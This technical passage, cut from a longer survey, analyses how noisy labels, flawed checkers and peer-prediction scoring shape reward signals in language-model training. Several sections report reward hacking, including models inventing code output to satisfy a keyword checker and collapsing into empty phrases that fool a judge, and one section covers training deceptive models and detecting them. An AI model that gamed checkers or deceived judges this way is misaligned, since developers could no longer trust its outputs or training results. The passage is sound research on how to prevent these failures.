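| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO with quality multiplied by variety | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The win rates come from a GPT-4o judge and are corrected for length. An answer can be different without being informative, for example because it contains an unusual mistake. Multiplying by quality limits the reward for such answers, but only if the reward model scores mistakes low. The method also doesn't help if the model never samples a specific answer.

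### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As training improves a model, more of its answers are good, and the reward model has to separate these from each other. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that mistakes in scoring the best answers do the most harm. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), so the trained policy draws most of its answers from those with the highest scores.

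Their formula shows that two equally accurate reward models can produce very different results. Suppose the original model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and β is 0.05. One reward model reverses the order of answers within the worse half and ranks the rest correctly. Another reverses the order within the better half instead. Both rank 75% of random pairs correctly and lead to the same KL divergence. But training with the first gives an average quality of about 0.95, while training with the second gives about 0.55, barely above the original 0.50.

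Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics, or checklists of weighted criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged which answers were better. The initial rubrics agreed with its judgments on 66.2% of answer pairs from the weaker of two models, but on only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger one. Ties counted as wrong, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the rubrics were worse than a coin toss at choosing between answers. But when two answers tie, the better one gets no extra reward.

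To separate strong answers, GPT-4.1 was shown two of them and asked to add or refine criteria that captured the difference. In one medical example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion was a call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer included. If the original criteria had a total weight of 20 and the new one had a weight of 3, the reward gap would go from zero to 3/23, or 0.13. At β = 0.05, that would multiply the better answer's odds by about 14.

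The next table compares rubrics refined with pairs from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and a wider set of excellent models. The win rate is how often Qwen3-8B-Base, after training with each kind of rubric, beat Qwen3-8B (a stronger version of the same model) on medical questions.

| Rubric | Agreement on the stronger model's answers | Agreement on the weaker model's answers | Win rate after training |
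|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Agreement on the stronger answers and the win rate mostly rose together, though the last row has the highest win rate without the highest agreement. Each agreement figure comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so agreement may not differ between the last two rows. The shared judge is a more serious limitation, because a model trained on GPT-4.1's criteria has an advantage when GPT-4.1 is also the judge. The refined rubrics also did better on a separate medical test with criteria written by experts, scoring 0.351 compared with 0.300 for the initial ones.

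Repeatedly refining the rubrics on diverse answers also let training continue for longer before it did harm. Win rates stayed high for much longer before they began to fall, whereas with the initial rubrics or only one refinement, they peaked early and then fell quickly.

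## Wrong labels and unreliable checkers

The people and AI systems that compare answers for a reward model often prefer the wrong one, and automatic checkers make mistakes too. Random mistakes shrink the reward gap but keep its sign, as long as fewer than half of the judgments are wrong. Mistakes that favour hedges can reverse the gap, and collecting more data then makes training more certain to teach hedging.

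### Randomly flipped preference labels

Suppose careful judges would prefer a specific answer to a hedge 55% of the time, but random errors flip a share *e* of their labels. The specific answer wins a comparison if the judge prefers it and the label is intact, or if the judge prefers the hedge and the label is flipped. Its measured share of wins is

0.55(1 − *e*) + 0.45*e* = 0.5 + 0.05(1 − 2*e*)

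The specific answer stays ahead, but its lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model trained on such labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model, learns this weakened preference.

Wrong labels hardly change the standard error of the measured share, which is about 0.5/√*n* for *n* comparisons. A developer therefore needs 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels to detect the smaller lead equally well. The table gives the number of labels at which the expected lead reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. About half of all samples of that size would still miss the threshold by chance.

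| Labels flipped | Measured preference | Comparisons needed | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 to 45 | 384 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 54 to 46 | 600 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 53 to 47 | 1,067 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 52 to 48 | 2,401 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 51 to 49 | 9,604 | 0.04 |

The last column uses the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn preferences into scores. In this model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that one answer is preferred to the other. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the specific answer's odds by about 55, while a gap of 0.08 multiplies them by only about 5. Extra labels help estimate the smaller gap more precisely, but they don't restore the original gap.

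Wrong labels shrink the learned reward gap even more when preferences are strong. If every judge prefers the specific answer, clean labels put no limit on the gap. If 30% of labels are flipped, the specific answer wins only 70% of comparisons, so the gap can't exceed ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

### What noisy preferences cost in practice

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They collected earlier estimates of how often preference labels are wrong, which ranged from 19% to 37% for crowd workers and 21% to 37% for reward models. They then treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth, corrupted known shares of them, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the result.

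Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the original by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Under the sample-size formula, the number of labels needed also rises faster at higher noise. It grows by about half from no noise to 10%, and quadruples from 40% to 45%. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise, and did slight harm when the labels were completely random. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

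Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study training that stops after a limited number of steps, as is usual in practice. In their simplified model, preferences stay learnable as long as the noise rate is below 50% by a margin roughly proportional to √(log *N*/*N*), where *N* is the number of labels. Halving this margin therefore takes about four times as many labels, ignoring the logarithm. The margin also depends on how tightly the two kinds of example cluster in the model's internal representation. In their formula, lowering the measure of tightness from 2 to 0.2 multiplies the number of labels needed by about 30.

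Flipped labels still cause substantial losses in larger models. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with 20% of the preference labels flipped. The model scored 17.1% on an instruction-following test before training. A standard method called SimPO raised the score to 32.1% with the original labels but only 25.1% with the flips, which therefore removed almost half of the gain. Their own method, which gives less weight to preferences that a small change to the model would sharply weaken, kept 58% of its gain. Liang and colleagues report a much smaller loss for a method that filters out suspicious labels, at most 4% in win rate with 40% of labels flipped.

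Cho and colleagues also flipped labels in a pattern that favoured shorter answers. At flip rates of 20% or more, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. A remedy for random noise may therefore fail when the errors favour one kind of answer.

### Youden's index and the share of bad answers

A checker that marks answers as pass or fail can make a false pass, by accepting a bad answer, or a false failure, by rejecting a good one. Youden's index combines the two error rates:

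*J* = share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed

If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, *J* is the reward gap between a good answer and a bad one. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a checker that passes bad answers more often than good ones. A checker that errs at the same rate *e* in both directions has a *J* of 1 − 2*e*, the same factor as for flipped preference labels.

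Rad and colleagues use *J* to calculate how the share of bad answers, *p*, changes during training with GRPO. The share of all answers that pass is

*q* = share of good answers passed − *Jp*

The rewards therefore have a standard deviation σ of √(*q*(1 − *q*)). GRPO divides by σ, so a good answer's average advantage exceeds a bad one's by *J*/σ. Each update lowers the log odds of a bad answer in proportion to this difference times *p*(1 − *p*), which is small when nearly all answers are of one kind. Converting the change in log odds into a change in *p* brings in *p*(1 − *p*) again, which gives

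rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J*/σ) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

where η sets the size of the updates. The sign of *J* determines the direction. If *J* is positive, bad answers become rarer and eventually disappear. If *J* is zero, the reward doesn't push *p* either way, though chance can still move it. If *J* is negative, bad answers take over.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems and reversed some of the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems. The results after training are averages over five runs.

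| *J* | False passes | False failures | Predicted initial speed | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 61% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 33% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 27% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | −8% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The predicted speeds come from applying the equation to the starting model, with an adjustment for groups of eight answers and the assumption that all problems are equally hard. They rank the six settings correctly and help explain why false passes did more harm than false failures at the same *J*. At the start, 87% of the answers are bad, so a 70% false pass rate gives the wrong reward to 61% of all answers, compared with only 9% for a 70% false failure rate.

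Rad and colleagues link this result to their formula for late training, but that formula implies the opposite. Late in training, the share of bad answers falls as 1/*t*² without false failures but only as 1/*t* with them, where *t* is training time. False failures should therefore be the bigger problem once most answers are good.

The equation doesn't explain how much the model's performance fell at a *J* of −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and got no reward even when they were on the right track. These extra false failures would have lowered *J* further.

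### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues say that when *J* is positive, noise affects "rate, not fate", meaning that it slows learning but leads to the same end point. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with a positive *J* still ranged from 14.6% to 20.8%. Even if a model trained with more noise would eventually have caught up, a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a worse model.

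A KL penalty also changes where training ends up. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the reward and the pull towards the reference policy balance at a share of bad answers that depends on *J*. Suppose an informative answer starts out 10,000 times rarer than a hedge, β is 0.05, and training doesn't standardise the rewards. With a *J* of 0.7, the informative answer ends up over 100 times likelier than the hedge. With a *J* of 0.3, it remains about 25 times rarer however long training continues.

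*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors and finds mixed results. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for 30% of the questions, where *J* is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. In another set of experiments, with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from omitting a standard limit on update size.

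The pattern of random errors matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write code and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once. This reverses every advantage in the group, so at a noise rate of *e* the average advantage is 1 − 2*e* times its normal value. The average score late in training was within about 1 percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. Reversing the results for individual answers did more harm. At a 10% noise rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise. These comparisons rest on a few runs and 90 test problems.

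Small groups also produce many updates from which the model learns nothing. At the start of Rad and colleagues' training, about a third of the groups would contain no passing answer even with a perfect checker. If the checker wrongly fails 70% of correct answers, that share rises to 73%.

### Answers the model never samples

The equation confirms that training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, since *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when every answer is bad. With a perfect checker and very large groups, the time for rare good answers to grow to half of all answers is proportional to (2*p* − 1)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

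| Initial share of good answers | Time until half are good, relative to the first row | Chance that 16 samples include a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 81% |
| 1% | 3.7 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 375 | 0.0016% |
| None | Never | 0% |

The last column uses 16 samples because Rad and colleagues drew eight answers to each problem in each of two training passes. An answer with a probability of 0.1% is therefore very unlikely to be sampled on any one problem, although rewards on similar problems can raise its probability. Informative answers may be missing because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or because earlier training taught it to hide an ability.

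With few samples per prompt, a model can also lose informative answers by chance. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a small population can lose a rare gene, even a useful one. The random changes shrink with the square root of the number of samples per prompt, so halving them takes four times as many samples.

### Errors that favour hedges

Suppose a checker passes 80% of good specific answers, 10% of wrong specific answers and 85% of hedges. The reward gap between a good specific answer and a hedge is then −0.05. After about 460 samples of each kind, the hedges' average reward would be two standard errors higher, and more samples would only make the wrong ranking more certain. A checker that made random errors 40% of the time in both directions would be much less accurate on good specific answers, but it would rank them above hedges by two standard errors after about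 48 samples of each kind.

In practice, the hedge's advantage would be much larger, because the model can't be sure that a specific answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right passes 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of the time, so its gap is −0.33. Training would favour this answer only if the checker passed fewer than 52% of hedges.

The overall *J* could still look good. Suppose 30% of the untrained model's answers are good and specific, 50% are wrong and specific, and 20% are hedges. The checker then passes 31% of all the bad answers, which gives a *J* of 0.49. Training would reduce wrong answers at first, and the model would seem to improve. But hedges would become more common faster than good specific answers would, and as wrong answers disappeared, *J* would fall towards −0.05.

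Correcting for the average error rates makes this worse. The usual correction subtracts the false pass rate from each reward and divides the result by *J*, so that rewards average 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. Here it would double the hedge's lead over good specific answers, from 0.05 to 0.10. The designer would need to measure the pass rate for hedges separately.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested checker errors that favour a particular kind of answer. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker whose mistakes they had chosen. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Consistently marking one kind of correct answer wrong also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that kind of answer. For example, one model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English.

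Consistent false passes did lasting harm. In one version, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, so an approximate answer, like a hedge, was easier to get accepted than an exact one. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers passed, and learning stalled because almost every answer earned the same reward. A checker that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value gave worse results, even though it passed fewer wrong answers at first.

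In another version, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model usually added it to a proper calculation, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start and how often it goes with correct answers. Behaviour that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to fade if it is rare. A hedge never solves the problem, so by this rule models that already hedge often are most at risk. An accurate checker on every tenth step was enough to prevent the stall, but preventing the collapse took one on every second step.

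### Tests with real checkers

Most of these experiments used artificial errors. Gupta and Joshi also collected error rates measured on real checkers, from which *J* can be calculated:

| Checker | False passes | False failures | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, mathematics answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, mathematics answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
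| Weak language model, medical checklists | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak language model, science checklists | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

All of these are well above zero, so the equation predicts that training would work. But a judge that does well on average can still be prone to approving empty answers. Llama-3-70B, for example, approved 80.6% of answers that consisted only of a symbol or a stock opening phrase. In one training run with a judge prone to this error, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Retraining that judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all the collapses, but new phrases could still fool it.

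Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half of the test answers were correct, 81% accuracy means a *J* of 0.62, which should have been enough to improve the model if the errors were random.

Plesner and colleagues compared two language models as judges that predicted whether code would pass its tests. After training with the larger judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached by running the tests. With the smaller judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but more of the smaller judge's passes were false. The study had only one run with each judge.

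Models that check their own answers can be even weaker. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public code tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong answers and a checker for logic puzzles caught 35% to 56%. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13%, so its *J* can't exceed 0.13. But its rejections were nearly always correct, so they are more useful than its approvals.

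*J* can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model checker that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. If such a checker also rejected a fifth of good answers, its *J* would be 0.48 for the weak models and −0.03 for the strong ones. Their study compared different models rather than following one through training.

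*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is the most careful test of a real checker. Zhang trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about 105. Each version ran five times for 400 steps. The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward, but the resulting models did almost as well on new tasks as those trained with the stricter tests. The stricter tests raised the main model's score on new tasks by only 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

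About 15% of the main model's passing programs failed the stricter tests, and this share didn't shrink during training. It also stayed flat in a second model family and declined slightly in a third. A wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests passes them every time, so it earns the same reward as a correct one. Because the reward gap between the two is zero, the equation predicts no change in their relative shares, whatever the average *J* across all tasks. The persistence of these wrong programs is therefore compatible with the prediction that bad answers disappear when *J* is positive. On close inspection, about half of the main model's false passes were wrong programs. In most of the others, the stricter tests or the task itself were at fault.

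Zhang could predict where the false passes would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran them through both sets of tests. The share that passed only the original tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training.

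## Scoring answers against other models' answers

To check an answer, a developer needs something to compare it with, such as a known solution, a set of tests or a judge able to recognise mistakes, but some questions have none of these. Peer prediction instead rewards an answer for helping a third party predict another model's answer to the same question. Two models that have studied a question will have learned some of the same facts, so one model's answer is evidence about the other's. An answer that contains no information doesn't help with the prediction, so it earns no reward.

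Economists and computer scientists developed the method for people who review products or grade essays. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used it to evaluate and train language models.

### The algorithm

The models that answer the question are the participants. One or more other models, the experts, estimate probabilities and can be much weaker. Every score starts at zero, and the algorithm then goes through these steps:

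1. Pick a source, the participant whose answer will earn a score.
2. Pick a target, the participant whose answer an expert has to predict.
3. Pick an expert.
4. Add to the source's score: log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).
5. Add to the expert's score: log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) + log P(target's answer).
6. Repeat for every combination of source, target and expert.

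The expert estimates both probabilities in step 4 and sees the question each time. The source gains if its answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer. Step 5 uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, so an expert scores best by reporting its actual probabilities. Qiu and colleagues didn't need the expert scores in their experiments, because weak models worked as experts and other evidence suggests that weak models tend not to be deceptive.

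A language model can assign a probability to a whole essay by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. The prompt describes Alice and Bob as two students working independently. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The software then calculates the probability that the expert model assigns to Bob's actual answer. A second prompt leaves Alice out.

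The published pseudocode allows a participant to be its own target, but the proofs and the calculations below assume that source and target differ. If they were the same, a model that answered yes or no at random with equal probability would score ln 2, or 0.69, because an answer predicts itself perfectly.

### Shared information as the reward gap

If the source's answer says nothing about the target's, the expert's two probabilities are equal and step 4 adds log 1, which is zero. For an informative answer, and an expert with correct probabilities, the average addition is the mutual information between the two answers:

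reward gap = average of log [P(target's answer, given the source's answer) / P(target's answer)]

Suppose a question is equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and two models, the source and the target, are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Without the source's answer, the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5. The source earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 if the two agree and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446 if they don't. The average is 0.066 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

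The next table compares this gap with the gap produced by applying the log score to the true answer. The last column shows how many questions are needed for the average peer score to be two standard errors above zero.

| Accuracy of both models | How often they agree | Gap when scored against each other | Gap when scored against the truth | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.379 | 0.495 | 12 |
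| 80% | 68% | 0.066 | 0.193 | 113 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.013 | 0.082 | 614 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.0008 | 0.020 | 10,000 |

Let *d* be each model's edge over guessing, so that its accuracy is 0.5 + *d*. The models agree with probability 0.5 + 2*d*². When agreement is close to 50%, the mutual information is about twice the square of its distance from 50%, so

reward gap ≈ 2 × (2*d*²)² = 8*d*⁴

When the models' accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, their edge over guessing (50%) falls to a third, but the reward gap between informative and uninformative answers falls to about an eightieth, from 0.066 to 0.0008. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the larger gap multiplies the odds of an informative answer by 3.8, while the smaller one raises them by only 1.6%. If the models have different edges, the gap is about 8 times the product of the squared edges, so an informative answer gets little extra reward when the other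 model is nearly guessing.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they hold the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answers and honest probabilities then form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no one expects to gain by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives any participant or expert a higher expected score.

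The proof relies on the fact that altering an answer can't add information about someone else's. For example, if a source with 80% accuracy replaces half of its answers with coin tosses, its edge falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and its gap from 0.066 to 0.016. But swapping yes and no loses no information, so the scores would stay the same if everyone did it and the experts knew. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), whose *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* is the source of the original design, also allow for ties with such relabelled answers.

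The second theorem does not assume a shared prior. Participants and experts can have different beliefs, as long as these come from the same population and their variation is limited. It also averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Honesty is then only an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain more than a tolerance ε by deviating.

Such a guarantee doesn't rule out uninformative answers. In the proof, differences in beliefs can change the comparison between two strategies by up to the tolerance ε, so an honest answer beats an empty one by at least the reward gap minus ε. With ε = 0.01, this margin is at least 0.056 at 80% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the reward gap is only 0.0008, far below ε, so an empty answer might score higher.

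A smaller tolerance requires more models. The theorem asks for at least this many participants and this many experts:

16(*I* + *L*)/ε × log((*I* + *L*)/ε + number of possible answers/δ)

*I* is the most that one answer can change the log probability of another, *L* is the most that two models' log probabilities for the same answer can differ, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. However, the proof refers to a term with ε² instead of ε. Hoeffding's inequality, the proof's main tool, normally produces ε². The table shows both versions for a yes/no question with *I* + *L* = 1 and δ = 0.05.

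| Tolerance | Models of each kind, formula as stated | Models of each kind, with ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 630 | 7,900 |
| 0.066 (the gap at 80% accuracy) | 970 | 21,000 |
| 0.01 | 7,900 | 1.5 million |
| 0.0008 (the gap at 60% accuracy) | 140,000 | 360 million |

The gap falls with the fourth power of the models' edge, so halving the edge requires a tolerance ε that is 16 times smaller. Because the required number of models grows at least as fast as 1/ε², that takes over 256 times as many models. The main experiments used four participants and usually one expert, far too few for the theorem to apply. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so peer prediction could still work with so few models, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

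### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. They removed the multiple-choice options so the models had to write out their answers, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to repair the model with peer prediction.

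The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with about a sixtieth as many parameters. For each question, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one. Training the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs with DPO restored most of its lost accuracy. Training on a language-model judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

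This training used only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.001 between two answers would have counted as much as a gap of 1. However, noise reverses the order more often when the gap is small.

The experiment is also better evidence about lies than about empty answers. The deceptive model had instructions to give false but convincing answers, and the yes/no example suggests that lies are much easier to penalize. If a model with 80% accuracy always reports the opposite of what it believes, while the expert takes it to be honest, it earns −0.205 on average, which is 0.271 less than an honest model. That loss is about four times the loss from saying nothing, and the ratio is similar at 60% accuracy. Peer prediction could therefore correct a model that lies but give only a weak incentive against hedging.

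### Weak experts and strong judges

The same study tested how well scores from peer prediction and from language-model judges identified honest answers. The participants were copies of one model, instructed to answer either honestly or deceptively. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size difference between the participants and the expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger.

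Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer and has to rely on the source, so the source's honesty greatly affects the prediction. In the yes/no example, an expert that could always work out the correct answer would remove the reward gap entirely if the models' errors were independent. The source's answer would not improve the expert's prediction of the target, so every answer would have an expected score of zero.

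A separate test measured how strongly the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

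Peer prediction did better than the judge with the three smallest models and worse with the three largest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The largest judge produced the best result overall, so peer prediction is most useful when no judge of comparable strength exists.

Model size isn't the only factor in how often honest answers outscore deceptive ones. The honest version of Qwen2.5-7B outscored the deceptive one on 78.5% of questions with SmolLM-360M as the expert, 44.3% with the larger Qwen2.5-3B, and 74.1% with Qwen2.5-7B itself. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across areas of mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

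Three of the four participants were honest in the main setting, so the method might simply have rewarded similarity to the majority. Qiu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three model families, and the advantage of weak experts remained. But when at least two of the four Llama participants were deceptive and the expert was Mistral-7B, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers still earned more when two of the four participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

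A later training method reverses the gap by giving informative answers less weight. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and took the last answer as the reference. Each earlier model then trained to imitate its own answer, with less weight if that answer made the reference more probable. At their settings, an answer that leaves the reference's log probability unchanged gets a weight of 0.5, while one that raises it by 3 gets 0.27. Average accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics questions, which also supplied the training prompts. Since uninformative answers get more weight, the gains probably come from something else, such as seeing other models' answers during training.

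### When everyone gives the same empty answer

The standard objection to peer prediction is that giving no information can also be an equilibrium. Suppose all the other models answer every question with "it depends". The expert can predict this without help, so no answer from the source can improve the prediction, and informative and empty answers both get zero reward. By the first theorem, this equilibrium gives no more reward than honesty, but while the other models give empty answers, there is no reward gap to train a model to give informative ones.

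A partial return to informative answers produces only a small reward gap. If the target gives its real answer a tenth of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, its edge falls from 0.3 to 0.03. An honest source with 80% accuracy then earns about 0.0006, a hundredth of the original gap.

Simpler schemes do worse because they reward empty answers more than honest ones. If two models each score 1 when their answers match, honest models with 80% accuracy average 0.68, while models that always say yes average 1. *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) calls this the "naive agreement" problem. Two forecasting programs trained to agree would end up giving the same constant forecast, such as a 100% chance of success for every startup.

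Mechanisms that use several questions remove this advantage. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 scheme, two participants earn 1 if they give the same answer to the same question, and lose 1 if one's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third. They don't know which questions will determine the bonus and which the penalty. Participants who always say yes match both times, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest participants with 80% accuracy match 68% of the time on the same question and, by chance, 50% of the time on unrelated questions, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average.

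At 60% accuracy, the gap is 0.02, since it falls only with the square of the models' edge. This is much larger than 0.0008, but the rewards are also much noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Separating the average from zero by two standard errors would take about 5,000 rewards, half as many as with the log score, and each reward also uses two extra questions. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares mechanisms by their "sensitivity", which is how fast the expected score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. The division avoids mistaking a larger scale for a stronger incentive.

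*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the scheme to questions with more than two answers. On a five-point scale, for example, one grader's 1 also makes another's 2 more likely, so under the original scheme graders could earn more by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. The extended scheme, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as a match if one makes the other more likely than usual. An answer that ignores the question then earns zero on average, whatever the other participant does. When both participants are honest, they earn a positive amount on average, and no other strategy earns more. A designer who knows the highest cost of effort can scale up the payments to cover it.

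If the designer has to learn from the reports which answers tend to occur together, this guarantee also holds only to within a tolerance, ε. The number of questions needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and with 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes four times as many questions, and going from two possible answers to four takes eight times as many.

The mechanism also needs questions that look alike in advance. Suppose half of the questions concern events that happen 90% of the time, and the rest concern events that happen 10% of the time. Models that give only base-rate answers would say yes to the first kind and no to the second. Their answers would always match on the same question but only half the time on different questions. This gap of 0.5 is larger than the 0.18 for honest study. Taking the bonus and penalty questions from the same group would reduce the gap for base-rate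 answers to zero. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem if the expert knows the base rates, because the expert can then predict such answers from the question alone.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Participants can also agree on something real but irrelevant. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of essays that differ in quality, writing style and length. Graders who judge quality are right 70% of the time, those who judge style are right 90% of the time, and everyone can measure length perfectly. Good essays usually have good style, but length has nothing to do with quality. If all graders base their grades on the same feature, they earn the following:

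| Basis for the grades | Shared information | Bonus minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.013 | 0.08 |
| Style | 0.222 | 0.32 |
| Length | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Grading by length earns over 50 times as much reward as grading by quality on the first measure and six times as much on the second, and it takes less work. A grader who switched to length while the others judged quality would earn nothing, so graders would need to coordinate the switch. Copies of the same language model might do this without communicating, because they have the same tendencies.

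The reverse problem arises when only one participant knows something. In slides on their method, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no incentive to reveal a fact if no other participant or expert knows anything related to it. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one with a given fact, but call this a heuristic rather than a robust solution. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people say Florida, so an expert who knows that it is Maine may say Florida to match them.

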